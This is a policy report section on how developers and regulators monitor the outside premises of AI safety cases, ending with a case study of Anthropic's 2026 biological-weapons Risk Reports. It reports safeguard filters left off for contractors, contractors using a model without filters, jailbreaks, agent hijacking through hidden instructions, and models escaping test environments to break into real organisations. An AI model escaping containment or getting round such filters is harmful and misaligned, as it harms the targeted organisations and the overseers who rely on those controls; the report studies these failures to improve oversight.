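More generally, if c is the cost of a review, λ is the number of failures per year and h is the harm per year from an unnoticed failure, the best interval in years is

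T = √(2c / λh)

The best interval here is about five and a half months. The exact choice matters little, since any interval from three months to a year is at most about a third worse. The best interval halves if premises fail four times as often, and doubles if indicators catch three-quarters of the failures immediately, because reviews then have to catch only the remaining quarter. A developer with good triggers can therefore review less often and more carefully, provided someone checks that the triggers still work.

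The calculation leaves out how long a review takes. If each one takes three months, every failure lasts three months longer, which adds £120,000 of harm a year whatever the interval between reviews. That is more than two reviews a year would cost. The old threat reports took up to nine months to write, so producing them faster could have helped more than starting them more often. An AI developer could similarly save time by keeping the evidence for each premise up to date between reviews.

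The formula also treats all premises alike. In the worked register, the premise about other models is four times as likely to fail within a year as the premise about attackers' means. The developer could check the first every month and the second every quarter, and review the whole safety case twice a year. It should also bring reviews forward before decisions it cannot reverse, such as publishing a model's weights, as the Pentagon does before committing to production.

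An early review of one premise should not postpone the scheduled review of the others. If a new open-weight model leads the developer to repeat its biology tests in March, those tests will not show whether DNA suppliers are still checking their customers, so the developer should still review that premise on its original date.

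## Who should monitor the assumptions: developers, regulators and institutes

The developer is not always the best choice to carry out the reviews and watch the triggers. The World Internet Conference recommends dividing responsibility for AI risks according to how much control each organisation has, what information it can get and how well it can respond. These criteria are sensible, but they leave out motive. A developer with full control and good information may still prefer not to discover that its product has become riskier.

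There is little other guidance on who should monitor the assumptions. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) matches unsolved problems with the organisations best placed to work on them, but leaves out monitoring and review to keep the project manageable.

### Who can see, judge and act on each change

The table applies four questions to each family of external premise and gives the monitor that the answers favour.

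| Family | Who can see a change | Who can judge it | Who might prefer to miss it | Who can act | Best monitor, and why |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | Police, intelligence agencies, security companies, and AI companies on their own services | Analysts who can combine these sources | Developers, because more capable attackers mean a higher estimate of risk | Police can make arrests, and developers can ban users | A government body, because it can combine secret evidence with companies' reports |
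| Other models | The maker before release, and anyone afterwards | Teams with private tests | Any developer whose argument the result would weaken | The maker of a hosted model, but nobody can recall an open one | A public institute, because it can give every model the same test |
| Defences | DNA suppliers, software makers and hospitals | Specialist agencies, such as NIST for DNA screening | The defenders, who could look careless, and developers who rely on them | The defenders and their regulators | A specialist agency or regulator, because it can run unannounced tests or demand records |
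| Rivals and governments | Insiders at first, then everyone | Policy and legal staff | Developers who want to cite a careless rival, and governments whose programmes are late | The rival or government concerned | The developer, because most of the evidence is public and its meaning depends on the developer's argument |

A developer has a reason to overlook a strong open-weight model if its safety case assumes there is none, and to exaggerate that model's abilities if its safety case argues that its own system adds little risk beyond what existing models already pose. An institute that chooses the test of the open-weight model in advance guards against both biases.

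The people who notice a change in outside defences are rarely the ones who need to know about it. A hospital knows when it has fallen behind on security patches, and an AI developer decides whether to restrict a hacking model, but neither has to tell the other. Whoever monitors assumptions about these defences therefore needs a way to collect the information and a list of developers to warn.

Outsiders can measure the facts a safety case relies on, but the developer has to keep track of which arguments depend on each fact. In the worked register, nobody outside the company would know that claim C depends on DNA screening unless the company told them.

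### What European law requires

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce large-scale ("systemic") risks and to report serious incidents. The article does not mention changes in the outside world as a reason to repeat an assessment.

The details are in the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Signing the code is optional. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that developers can also show in other ways that they comply with the Act.

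Developers who sign agree to gather "model-independent information" about each systemic risk. The suggested methods include studying what other models on the market can do, searching incident databases, forecasting trends and interviewing experts. These methods are only examples, so a developer could probably meet the commitment without measuring any defences.

Before putting a model on the market, the developer must write a Model Report for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The report must justify the claim that the risks are acceptable and list the reasonably foreseeable conditions in which that justification would no longer hold. This list is close to the "what would make it false" field of an assumption register. If one of those conditions occurs, the developer must update the report. Other grounds include a serious incident or near miss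 involving a similar model, and developments that suggest the risk assessment is materially inaccurate.

The Code therefore treats some outside changes as reasons to reassess, although its examples do not mention attackers' resources or society's defences. The duty to update is clearer for changes the developer has listed. If the company in the worked register had listed "DNA suppliers stop fewer than 95% of dangerous orders", it would clearly have to update its report when that happened. If the company had not listed it, an update might still be required, but the AI Office would have to argue that the company had reasonable grounds to think its justification had failed.

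The Code also has two gaps. A developer must complete an update within "a reasonable amount of time", with no fixed limit. Developers must also normally update the reports on their most capable models every six months, but they can skip this if the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools have not changed. The exception therefore applies when only the outside world has changed, which is when external premises matter most. The general duty to update remains, but it takes effect only when the developer has reason to believe that something is wrong, and a developer that doesn't monitor its external premises may never have such a reason.

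An outside change can even reduce a developer's duties. A model is exempt from the Code's security commitment if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download, presumably because thieves would gain little by stealing it. A developer that uses this exemption needs reliable tests of open-weight models.

The deadlines for incidents are much shorter. After learning that its model was involved, a developer has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. These reports will help the AI Office notice failed premises, but only after harm has occurred. They go to the authorities and not to other developers, whose safety cases may share the same premises.

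### The Commission's powers since August 2026

The European Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. Under Article 91, it can request documents and information from a developer. Under Article 93, it can request better safeguards if its own evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk. It can also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

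The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how evaluations work. It entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). The Commission can demand the same access to a model as the developer's employees have, including its weights, and can require the developer to turn off logging so that the developer cannot watch the tests.

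The regulation also contains current law's closest equivalent to a power to reopen a safety case. After closing proceedings that could have led to a fine, the Commission can reopen them if there is "a significant change to the systemic risks posed by" the model. This wording does not require the model to have changed, so a sharp fall in DNA screening could arguably qualify. However, the clause covers only proceedings against a developer suspected of breaking the rules, not every safety case whose premises have failed.

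### State laws in California and New York

California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The state's governor signed the final amendments on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026) reports that much of the act's final text came from SB 53.

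Under the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), a large developer must review its framework at least once a year and describe any criteria that trigger an update, but the developer chooses those criteria. It must publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a new or substantially modified model. Every three months, or on another agreed schedule, it must send a new state office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. None of these duties depends on a change in the outside world. California's law has the same gap. Davis Polk, a law firm, says both laws require developers to write, publish and follow a framework.

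| Rule | Regular review | Time to report a serious incident | Are outside changes a reason to reassess? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | No interval | Without undue delay | Not mentioned |
| EU Code of Practice | Model Report every six months, with exceptions, and framework every year | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Some are, including conditions the developer has listed |
| California's SB 53 | Framework every year | 15 days | Not mentioned |
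| New York's RAISE Act | Framework every year | 72 hours | Not mentioned, but developers can add their own triggers |

New York's definition of catastrophic risk does take into account what information is already available. It excludes information that people can find in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose AI model). A developer can therefore point to a textbook, but not to a rival's chatbot or an open-weight model, which rules out the marginal-risk argument that a model adds little risk because other models already provide similar information.

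### What the public institutes and the industry forum can do

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is well placed to monitor other models, because it tests systems from competing companies and can keep its tests private. It also works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which knows about attacks that victims have not made public. But AISI is a research body, not a regulator, and it cannot order a company to revise a safety case or withdraw a model.

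Its American counterpart, CAISI, is part of NIST and also works with companies largely through voluntary agreements. CAISI's tests of Chinese open-weight models provide the kind of baseline that many American safety cases need. NIST also runs the monthly tests of DNA screening, so it already collects evidence on two of the four families. It could publish the results together and note which common premises they affect.

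Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in 2023. Its members can use it to exchange findings on misuse. For example, Amazon's safety framework commits the company to sharing "threat patterns and indicators" through the Forum. This could be faster and more detailed than public reporting. But the Forum depends on the companies whose safety arguments it would have to question, so it is better suited to sharing evidence than to deciding whether a premise has failed.

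AISI and CAISI can test a model but have no general access to hospitals' patching records, while the Forum sees misuse on its members' services but not on models people run at home. Many countries have little capacity of their own to fill these gaps. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries and found that most had relatively well-prepared institutions but were weaker at technical evaluation and checking compliance.

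### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given employee-like access to six staff at METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo studies whether models deceive their developers, while Transluce and Goodfire study how models behave and what happens inside them. Each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the assessor to delay publication.

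| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Six METR staff | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each assessor |
| Publication | No veto by the company | Independent publication |
| Company's control | Narrow redactions | Redactions of confidential information and requests for delay |

These evaluators would be most useful for checking how a company handles its own register. They could find out whether a trigger had gone off, when its owner noticed, and whether managers had pressed for a convenient interpretation. They have no special knowledge of the outside world, so they could not learn from inside Anthropic whether hospitals were patching more slowly. METR works with both companies and might notice if they reached opposite conclusions about the same fact, but confidentiality could prevent it from telling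 either of them.

Anthropic compared its METR evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks. The comparison is fair in terms of access, but a bank examiner works for an agency that can give the bank orders, while METR can only publish criticism that the company is free to ignore.

Evaluators that developers have paid or contracted may also find it harder to work for a regulator. When the Commission appoints an independent expert, it has to consider any contract the expert has had with the developer or any other developer over at least the previous 12 months. Such a contract does not automatically exclude an organisation like METR, but a regulator that wants both experience and independence may have few candidates.

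### Responsibilities inside a company

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer oversees the company's safety policy. In the May 2025 version, the officer's duties included approving relevant training and deployment decisions and making sure the policy had enough resources. Staff could report violations to the officer anonymously and could take reports about the officer's own conduct to the board.

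This arrangement makes one person clearly responsible, but that person both approves releases and monitors the assumptions behind them. Someone who has approved a release may find it hard to announce a month later that one of those assumptions was false. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* raises a similar concern about the policy, which did not make clear whether the officer was mainly a decision-maker or an adviser who challenged decisions.

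The Long-Term Benefit Trust does not run Anthropic's product teams, so it would be a suitable place to send a list of failed or overdue premises. It must now approve some reports that rely on marginal risk. Under the 2025 policy, it received the company's reports on models and safeguards, and Anthropic consulted it on changes to the policy. It would still depend on staff for the facts, so it would need the right to speak directly to the register's owners.

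The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* offers a clearer division, with four kinds of responsibility. Applied to a register, they might work like this:

- Ownership: the executive in charge of a product makes sure that someone responds when a premise fails.
- Support and monitoring: a risk officer who does not run research or products maintains the register and decides whether a trigger has gone off.
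- Assurance: internal auditors check a sample of entries, including some that the owners say are still true.
- Oversight: a board committee sees every failed premise and every missed deadline.

A small developer cannot employ all these people, and the Code allows smaller companies simpler arrangements. It is most important to separate the person who judges the premise from the person who wants to release the product.

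### How developers' frameworks scored

SaferAI, a French non-profit, first published its scores for the safety frameworks of 12 companies in December 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* used 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how companies identify, analyse and reduce risks, and how they assign responsibility, with equal weight for each area. Two researchers gave the initial scores and two others checked them for consistency.

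Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best practice in the group on each criterion would have scored 54%, so most companies could improve a lot by adopting practices already in use.

The most relevant criterion was whether companies monitored changes outside their models that affect risk, such as what attackers can do or how much it costs them to get more out of a model. Ten of the 12 companies scored 10% or less. They tracked their models' capabilities but few other signs of risk. Google DeepMind scored 50%, partly for considering its own progress in using AI to speed up AI research, which is useful information but hardly a measure of attackers or defences. Meta scored 25% for recognising that cost may become less of a barrier to misuse.

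The results for responsibility were also poor. The median score for having an executive risk officer was zero, and seven companies scored zero for internal audit. Only OpenAI and Naver scored above 25% for a board committee that oversees risk. Google DeepMind's earlier framework named three councils that reviewed safety decisions, but the next version replaced them with an "appropriate governance function". An outsider could not learn from that version whom to contact about a failed premise.

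These scores measure published promises, not practice. Anthropic's dark-web searches for jailbreaks, for example, are outside monitoring whether or not its framework mentions them. But regulators and customers cannot rely on monitoring that a company has never promised to do. The benchmark was also deliberately demanding, and the study assessed a version of Anthropic's policy that the company replaced in February 2026. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third, so the ranking warrants some caution. Even so, almost every company scored low on outside monitoring, and small disagreements about scoring would not change that.

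### Letting each developer keep its own register

The best argument for having developers monitor their own assumptions is that they know their safety cases and can act quickly. When a new jailbreak appears, they can identify the claims it affects the same day and change their safeguards without asking anyone. They can also keep sensitive details inside the company.

The main objection to developers monitoring their own assumptions is self-interest. In the earlier example, a restriction that cost £2 million and could prevent £20 million of harm was worthwhile if the chance of a failed premise was above 10%. But if the developer would bear only £4 million of that harm, through lawsuits and lost customers, and considered only its own costs, it would wait until the chance was above 50%. (The figures are invented.) This delay can happen without dishonesty if staff ask for another test each time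 the evidence is inconvenient.

Publishing the triggers would help, because outsiders could see when one had been met. But a developer could still choose weak triggers or leave out the premises most likely to fail.

### Having a public body publish shared baselines

A public body could measure facts that many safety cases rely on, such as the hacking ability of the best open-weight model or the share of DNA orders that suppliers stop. This would prevent each developer from choosing the source that best suits its case, and it would cost less. If 12 developers each made five measurements a quarter at £20,000 per measurement, they would spend £4.8 million a year in total. A public body could make the same five measurements each quarter for £400,000 a year. For £2.4 million, half of what the developers would spend, it could run tests six times as large, which would produce fewer false alarms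 and misses.

Such a body could be slow. New York's new office must publish a yearly report that covers relevant developments, but the first is not due until January 2028. Yearly reports alone would be of little use for tracking a premise about open-weight models, because such a premise can fail within months. But a public body can also work quickly, as AISI and CAISI did when they published their preliminary assessment of Kimi K3 a week after its launch.

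Secrecy may be harder to avoid. The body might know from intelligence that a premise had failed but be unable to explain how. It could still publish the exact premise, the date and a verdict such as "holds", "in doubt" or "failed". It could also give the evidence to a few cleared staff at each developer. The public would have to trust the verdict, so somebody independent should check a sample of the secret evidence.

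A public baseline also does not force anyone to act. A developer could accept that DNA screening had worsened and then claim that its safety case had never depended on that screening. Preventing this would require the developer to tell the body in advance which baselines its argument used.

### Giving an independent body the power to reopen a case

This arrangement takes the decision away from the people who would profit from delay. The body would only have to show that a premise the developer had relied on was now in serious doubt, not that the model was dangerous. The developer would then have to produce a new argument by a deadline. This treats the failure of an outside premise as a normal event that need not be the developer's fault.

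Today the organisations that could monitor these assumptions well mostly lack authority. AISI and METR have the expertise but no power to compel a company. New York's office can require further reports but cannot withdraw a model. The Commission has the strongest powers, and under Article 90 of the AI Act a scientific panel of independent experts can alert it to a suspected risk. But the Commission needs initial evidence that the developer has broken the law before it can impose urgent interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, and a developer may have broken no law if its premise failed because hospitals cut their security budgets.

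The Commission could instead evaluate the model and then request safeguards, but that would take longer. Its authority also covers only the European market. Any power to reopen a safety case would be more useful for hosted models than for open-weight ones, which nobody can recall once released.

These arrangements work better together. Suppose an open-weight model comes out on 1 March and scores 57 on the biology test in the worked register, above the trigger of 55. A public institute publishes the score by 15 March. The developer then starts its six-week test of what people can do with both models together, which should finish by 26 April. Evaluators inside the company confirm that the test has begun and that nobody has quietly changed the trigger. A regulator steps in only if the developer misses the deadline.

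Developers have no legal duty to respond to the score. A developer could partly create one by including the trigger and the deadline in its published framework. New York could then enforce them from January 2027, when a large developer that fails to follow its own framework will face a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. But a developer can avoid this risk by not publishing a trigger, so the law currently gives companies a reason to keep their promises vague.

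## A published safety argument followed through 2026: Anthropic's Risk Reports on biological weapons

In February 2026, Anthropic judged that the catastrophic risk from its models helping people make known chemical or biological weapons was "very low but not negligible". In August, it raised its February rating to "low" because it had found that some of the filters the argument relied on had been off for tens of thousands of contractors. The two Risk Reports show how the premises of a real safety argument held up over several months.

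### The February argument

The argument is about individuals and small groups with limited resources, and prioritizes biological threats that could cause a pandemic. Anthropic could not rule out that its stronger models, such as Claude Opus 4.6, would give these people significant help, so it relied on safeguards, mainly automated filters that block dangerous requests and answers.

The case for the safeguards has three main premises:

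- A weapons project takes months, and a non-expert would need dozens of answers spread over weeks or months.
- Jailbreaks that work across the whole subject and leave the model's abilities intact are rare, at least among those the public can find.
- Attackers cannot easily exploit the exemptions that let some trusted customers use the models without filters.

Anthropic vets exempt customers by hand. One life sciences company could have up to 10,000 exempt users, and a few hundred people elsewhere had exemptions. Government staff with security clearances could also use a separate version without filters. Anthropic considered it unlikely but not implausible that an attacker would exploit an exemption.

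The second premise is much more reassuring if the first is true and attackers need sustained help. Suppose a highly effective public jailbreak is available on one day in 10, independently each day, which fits Anthropic's earlier estimate of at most one day in 5 to 10. An attacker who needs help every day for two months will almost always be blocked, but one who needs only a single long session has a 99.8% chance of at least one suitable day in that time. The true chance may be far lower, because real jailbreaks would probably be available for several days in a row and then disappear, and Anthropic knew of no public ones since May 2025.

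### What follows if attackers need only brief help

Anthropic acknowledged that it could not be confident about the first premise. Someone might get a detailed plan in one session and carry it out without further help. Anthropic said the safeguards would still reduce the risk in that case, because the filters are also meant to block brief requests and many jailbreaks make the model less capable. It would be less confident about the size of the reduction.

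In one of Anthropic's own experiments, participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, while those who also had Claude Opus 4 without safeguards scored 63%, give or take 13 points, or about 2.5 times as high. Anthropic's threshold for requiring stronger safeguards was 2.8 times the control score, or 70%. The result fell short of that by less than the margin of error, and Anthropic applied the stronger safeguards anyway.

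Two days of help improved the plans considerably, but every participant made critical errors, and building a weapon takes much more than a better plan. A more direct test would give one group a single session and another continuing access, then compare their results on a harmless project of similar difficulty.

thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, agrees that sustained help is probably more dangerous, but objects that an attacker may be stuck on only one or a few problems, in which case a single answer could make a large difference. The premise is also only partly about the outside world, because a more capable model can fit more useful help into one session.

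If attackers need weeks of help, the developer has many chances to notice them. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) explains that Anthropic is moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days, partly because a weapons project may involve no single request that looks harmful. A project lasting several months would outlast those records, so investigators would never see all of it at once.

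### The seven things Anthropic monitors

The February report lists seven things Anthropic watches in case the argument stops holding. The table compares them with the fields of an assumption register.

| What Anthropic monitors | Kind of premise | Indicator | Numerical trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| The threat, including how long attackers need access, how many there are and how complex the work is | External | None named | None |
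| Lasting changes in safeguards | Internal | A periodic inventory of deployed models | None |
| Differences between services | Internal | The same test prompts sent through Amazon's, Google's and Anthropic's own systems | Implied: any difference in what the filters block |
| Public jailbreaks | External | Bounty reports and dark-web searches | None, apart from the earlier estimate of one day in 5 to 10 |
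| Access controls | Internal, with an external indicator | Reports of leaked credentials | None |
| Whether the filters cover every dangerous area | Internal | Expert advice and internal tests | None |
| Whether the bug bounty still works | External | Black-market prices and the number of active testers | Implied: a price above the top reward of $45,000 |

None of the seven has a named owner or a review date. The closest thing to a date is Anthropic's promise, elsewhere in the section, that its next Risk Report will return to the time it takes to fix jailbreaks, which had been longer than the company hoped. Anthropic may keep owners and triggers in internal documents, and it removed some details from the public version for safety reasons.

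The first item covers the most important premise, but its monitoring is the least specific. Anthropic says it will "consider any significant changes" but not how it would learn of them. The list also omits two of the four families of external premise: other developers' models and society's defences, such as DNA screening. A reader cannot tell whether Anthropic counts some of these under the complexity of the work.

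### Eleven months without filters

Anthropic published its second Risk Report on 14 August, covering events up to 15 July. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes in detail the most serious failure covered in the report's biology section.

AI companies pay people, often through outside vendors, to talk to their models and rate the answers. From May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with these filters, until April 2026, the filters did not block anything on the platforms these people used. About 50,000 people had access, most of whom could hold open-ended conversations with the models, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. The vendors vetted these workers, but many vendors could not have screened out even the less skilled attackers the filters were meant to stop. Anthropic wrote that before April 2026 an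 attacker could probably have got a job at one of these vendors.

The cause was a setting meant only for internal use. It turned off both the blocking and the record of what the filters would have flagged, so there were no warnings to review.

Anthropic then had Claude Sonnet 5 search everything the contractors and other users of the platforms had written during those months. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from exercises in which people tried to get dangerous answers. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 chosen at random from the exercises. They found a few conversations that could have served good or bad purposes, but no clearly concerning misuse.

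Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short. This reasoning again relies on the premise that attackers need sustained help. If they don't, the filters protect less than Anthropic thought and the gap mattered more. The average contractor also had about 2,660 exchanges, so someone could have spread a long project over many short conversations. The shortness of the conversations is reassuring only if reviewers also looked at each person's conversations together.

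If Anthropic knows how many of the deliberate exercises contained dangerous requests, it can measure how reliable the search was by calculating what share of those Sonnet 5 flagged. A high share would make the lack of other findings much more convincing.

### What the gap implies for external premises

The failed premise was internal and of a kind already on the list. Anthropic said it regularly inventoried where its models ran and checked that the safeguards still worked there. It had also written that it expected the filters to be down only rarely, and that it would treat such periods as somewhat worse than periods when a universal jailbreak was available. The filters on the vendor platforms had already been down for about nine months when it published that statement.

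The inventory missed the problem because, as Anthropic now says, the February report did not count these platforms as a source of risk. Their users outnumbered the commercial customers with exemptions by almost five to one. Checking known services more often would not have helped. A better indicator would compare the total number of exchanges with the number the filters examined. Any unexplained difference would show that some traffic was bypassing the filters, even if nobody knew which platform it came from.

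This should reduce confidence in monitoring external premises, which is usually harder. Anthropic controlled the setting, could date the failure to the month and could search the stored conversations. It cannot do the same for a premise about how many people are trying to make a weapon. If that number doubled last year, there may be no record to search, and Anthropic could not reverse the change by correcting a setting.

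But one failure does not show that external premises fail more often than internal ones, and outsiders can help check some external premises. Governments, security companies and researchers can all look for public jailbreaks, whereas only Anthropic could see how it had configured a vendor platform. A developer should therefore get outside help with external premises and check its internal ones especially carefully.

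### The seven items after February

The gap was not the only development that affected the list.

| Item on the February list | What people learned by October 2026 |
|---|---|
| The threat | Anthropic still relied on attackers needing sustained help |
| Lasting changes in safeguards | Vendor platforms had run without the filters for 11 months |
| Differences between services | February's assessment had not counted those platforms |
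| Public jailbreaks | AISI was much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other sources, according to thezvi |
| Access controls | Contractors had obtained a key to models they were not supposed to use |
| Filter coverage | Anthropic had cut the biology requests blocked on Claude Fable 5 by about 85% |
| The bug bounty | An automated system had outperformed the human testers |

The contractors had exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform, which let them use Mythos Preview without the biology filters for about two weeks. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip and contained it within 90 minutes. The indicator on its list, reports of leaked credentials for sale or in the open, had not revealed the problem.

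Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that the 85% cut was meant to reduce false alarms and that the filters still block work such as virology. The cut may therefore have had little effect on safety. But news of it came on 7 August, after the period the Risk Report covered and a week before the report was published, so the report's description of the safeguards was partly out of date when it appeared.

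The bug bounty result affects the premise that jailbreaks are rare. In February, Anthropic argued that even fairly extensive testing had found only a limited number of jailbreaks. Its bounty had attracted more than 100 active testers a month. In October, Anthropic compared an automated system with the best bounty entries on eight questions for each of three generations of filters. The system did better in 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied in the other. It took one or two days, while the bounties had taken weeks or months.

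So people found few jailbreaks partly because of how hard they had searched. Attackers may lack Anthropic's resources and knowledge of its filters, but they can automate their searches too. The two February indicators for the bounty, black-market prices and the number of testers, might not have changed. The company reported the result as a safety goal completed ahead of schedule, which is fair, because it can now find and fix weaknesses sooner. But the result is also a good reason to re-examine the premise, which the announcement does not do.

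Meanwhile, the models improved. In February, Anthropic was highly uncertain whether its best models could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. By September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 stated that these models could meaningfully help such a person. The safety argument now depends more on the safeguards, and Fable 5.1 has the same biological safeguards as Fable 5.

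### Putting numbers on the outside world

Both Risk Reports also cover new weapons designed to be worse than anything known. Anthropic rated this risk "low", with substantial uncertainty. In February, it said only that a catastrophe would require several unlikely steps. According to thezvi, the August report estimates the probability of each step: a 1% to 10% chance that a given well-resourced group attempts such a weapon, a 1% to 10% chance that an attempt succeeds, and a 5% to 20% chance per decade that someone then uses the weapon or releases it by accident.

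With ten such groups, the highest figures give a risk of 10 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, or 1 in 50 per decade, and the lowest give 1 in 20,000. These match the extremes that thezvi reports. The range is wide, but the numbers make the external premises much easier to check. The risk doubles if the number of groups doubles.

thezvi thinks several of the estimates are too low, and points out that Anthropic itself cites credible evidence of secret weapons programmes. Having a programme does not necessarily mean attempting something worse than any known disease. But if one of the ten groups were certain to make such an attempt, the highest estimate would almost double and the lowest would rise elevenfold. Intelligence about a single programme could therefore matter a great deal, and a register should name someone to look for it.

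Anthropic also changed the threshold at which it requires more protection against new weapons. The old threshold covered models that could "significantly help" the relevant groups, and since May the threshold has covered models that can replace scarce human experts. According to The Next Web, Anthropic accepts in its August report that its models may give these groups significant uplift but concludes that they do not meet the new threshold. Anthropic said the new wording better matched the threat. That may be true, but the models might have crossed the old threshold, so a reader should compare them with both.

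Another estimate in the August report depends on criminals' behaviour. Some customers run AI agents that are exempt from the filters, and an attacker might hijack one by hiding instructions in text that it reads. Anthropic considers this extremely unlikely to help anyone make a weapon. As ai.rud.is explains, criminals already have a strong financial reason to hijack agents for free computing, yet no large operation is known to have succeeded. This argument is sensible and provides a useful indicator, because if criminals started selling computing obtained this way, the premise would weaken before anyone had used a hijacked agent to make a weapon.

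### Did an outside event lead to a reassessment?

There is no sign that a rival's model, a change in DNA screening or new evidence about attackers led Anthropic to reopen its biology argument before the August report. The outside tip about the contractors led to an investigation, but it concerned Anthropic's own access controls. Anthropic's misuse report, which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, came out in September, after the second Risk Report.

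Outside events did lead to reassessments in cybersecurity. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. In response, Anthropic searched the records of its own tests. Nine days later, it published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, which reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations.

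Between 25 and 28 July, AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times, using several models with internet access and without the usual safeguards. In ten runs, a model acted against real targets. There were 19 such actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5. Anthropic then raised its rating for the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", even though the tests took place after the period its report covered and it thought its formal argument probably still supported the lower rating.

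Anthropic can therefore respond to outside news within weeks. Both events involved AI models misbehaving in tests, which its staff would notice and could compare directly with their own work. Changes among attackers or DNA suppliers may attract less attention. Without published triggers, outsiders cannot tell whether nothing important changed in biology or whether nobody was checking.

### What outside reviewers can challenge

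METR's May review (METR, 2026) covered a different section of the February report, where Anthropic argued that the risk from its models automating research was very low. METR found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. It objected that the argument overlooked how much AI could speed up AI research before fully automating it. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing survey response as a negative answer, and it recommended larger surveys and indicators that would give earlier warning.

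METR used private material from Anthropic as well as the published text. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists this material, which includes an internal review of the report, some monitoring results and the survey questions. In May, METR objected to Anthropic's reasoning as well as its evidence.

Someone could challenge the biology argument in the same way. METR's objection about partial automation resembles thezvi's objection about brief help. In both cases, Anthropic focused on the clearest form of the danger and said less about weaker forms that might be enough. A reviewer could have raised this from the published text alone.

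The missing filters would have been much harder to find by reading, because Anthropic had not recognised the vendor platforms as a risk, and testing might have worked better. In February and March, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking the system that monitors Anthropic's internal use of AI and found several new weaknesses. A similar exercise in biology could send harmless test prompts through every route to a model, including those that contractors use.

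Anthropic also had Mythos 5 review the August report's section on misalignment. The model had access to internal messages and code, and its 24-minute review criticised one part as too reassuring. A model reviewing its own developer is not independent, but such a review could be a quick way to look for traffic that bypasses the filters.

In April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust gained the power to request outside reviews, but it did not request one for the August report. That report would have been a good occasion for one, because Anthropic had just corrected its previous biology rating and said that similar unknown problems were now more likely.

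Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the failure, its scale and the corrected rating. It says it did so partly to encourage other developers to look for the same gap, and The Next Web knows of no rival that has published anything comparable. But a company that searches its records and reports what it finds can look less safe than one that never searches. Regulators could reduce this disadvantage by asking every developer what share of its models' traffic its safeguards actually check.
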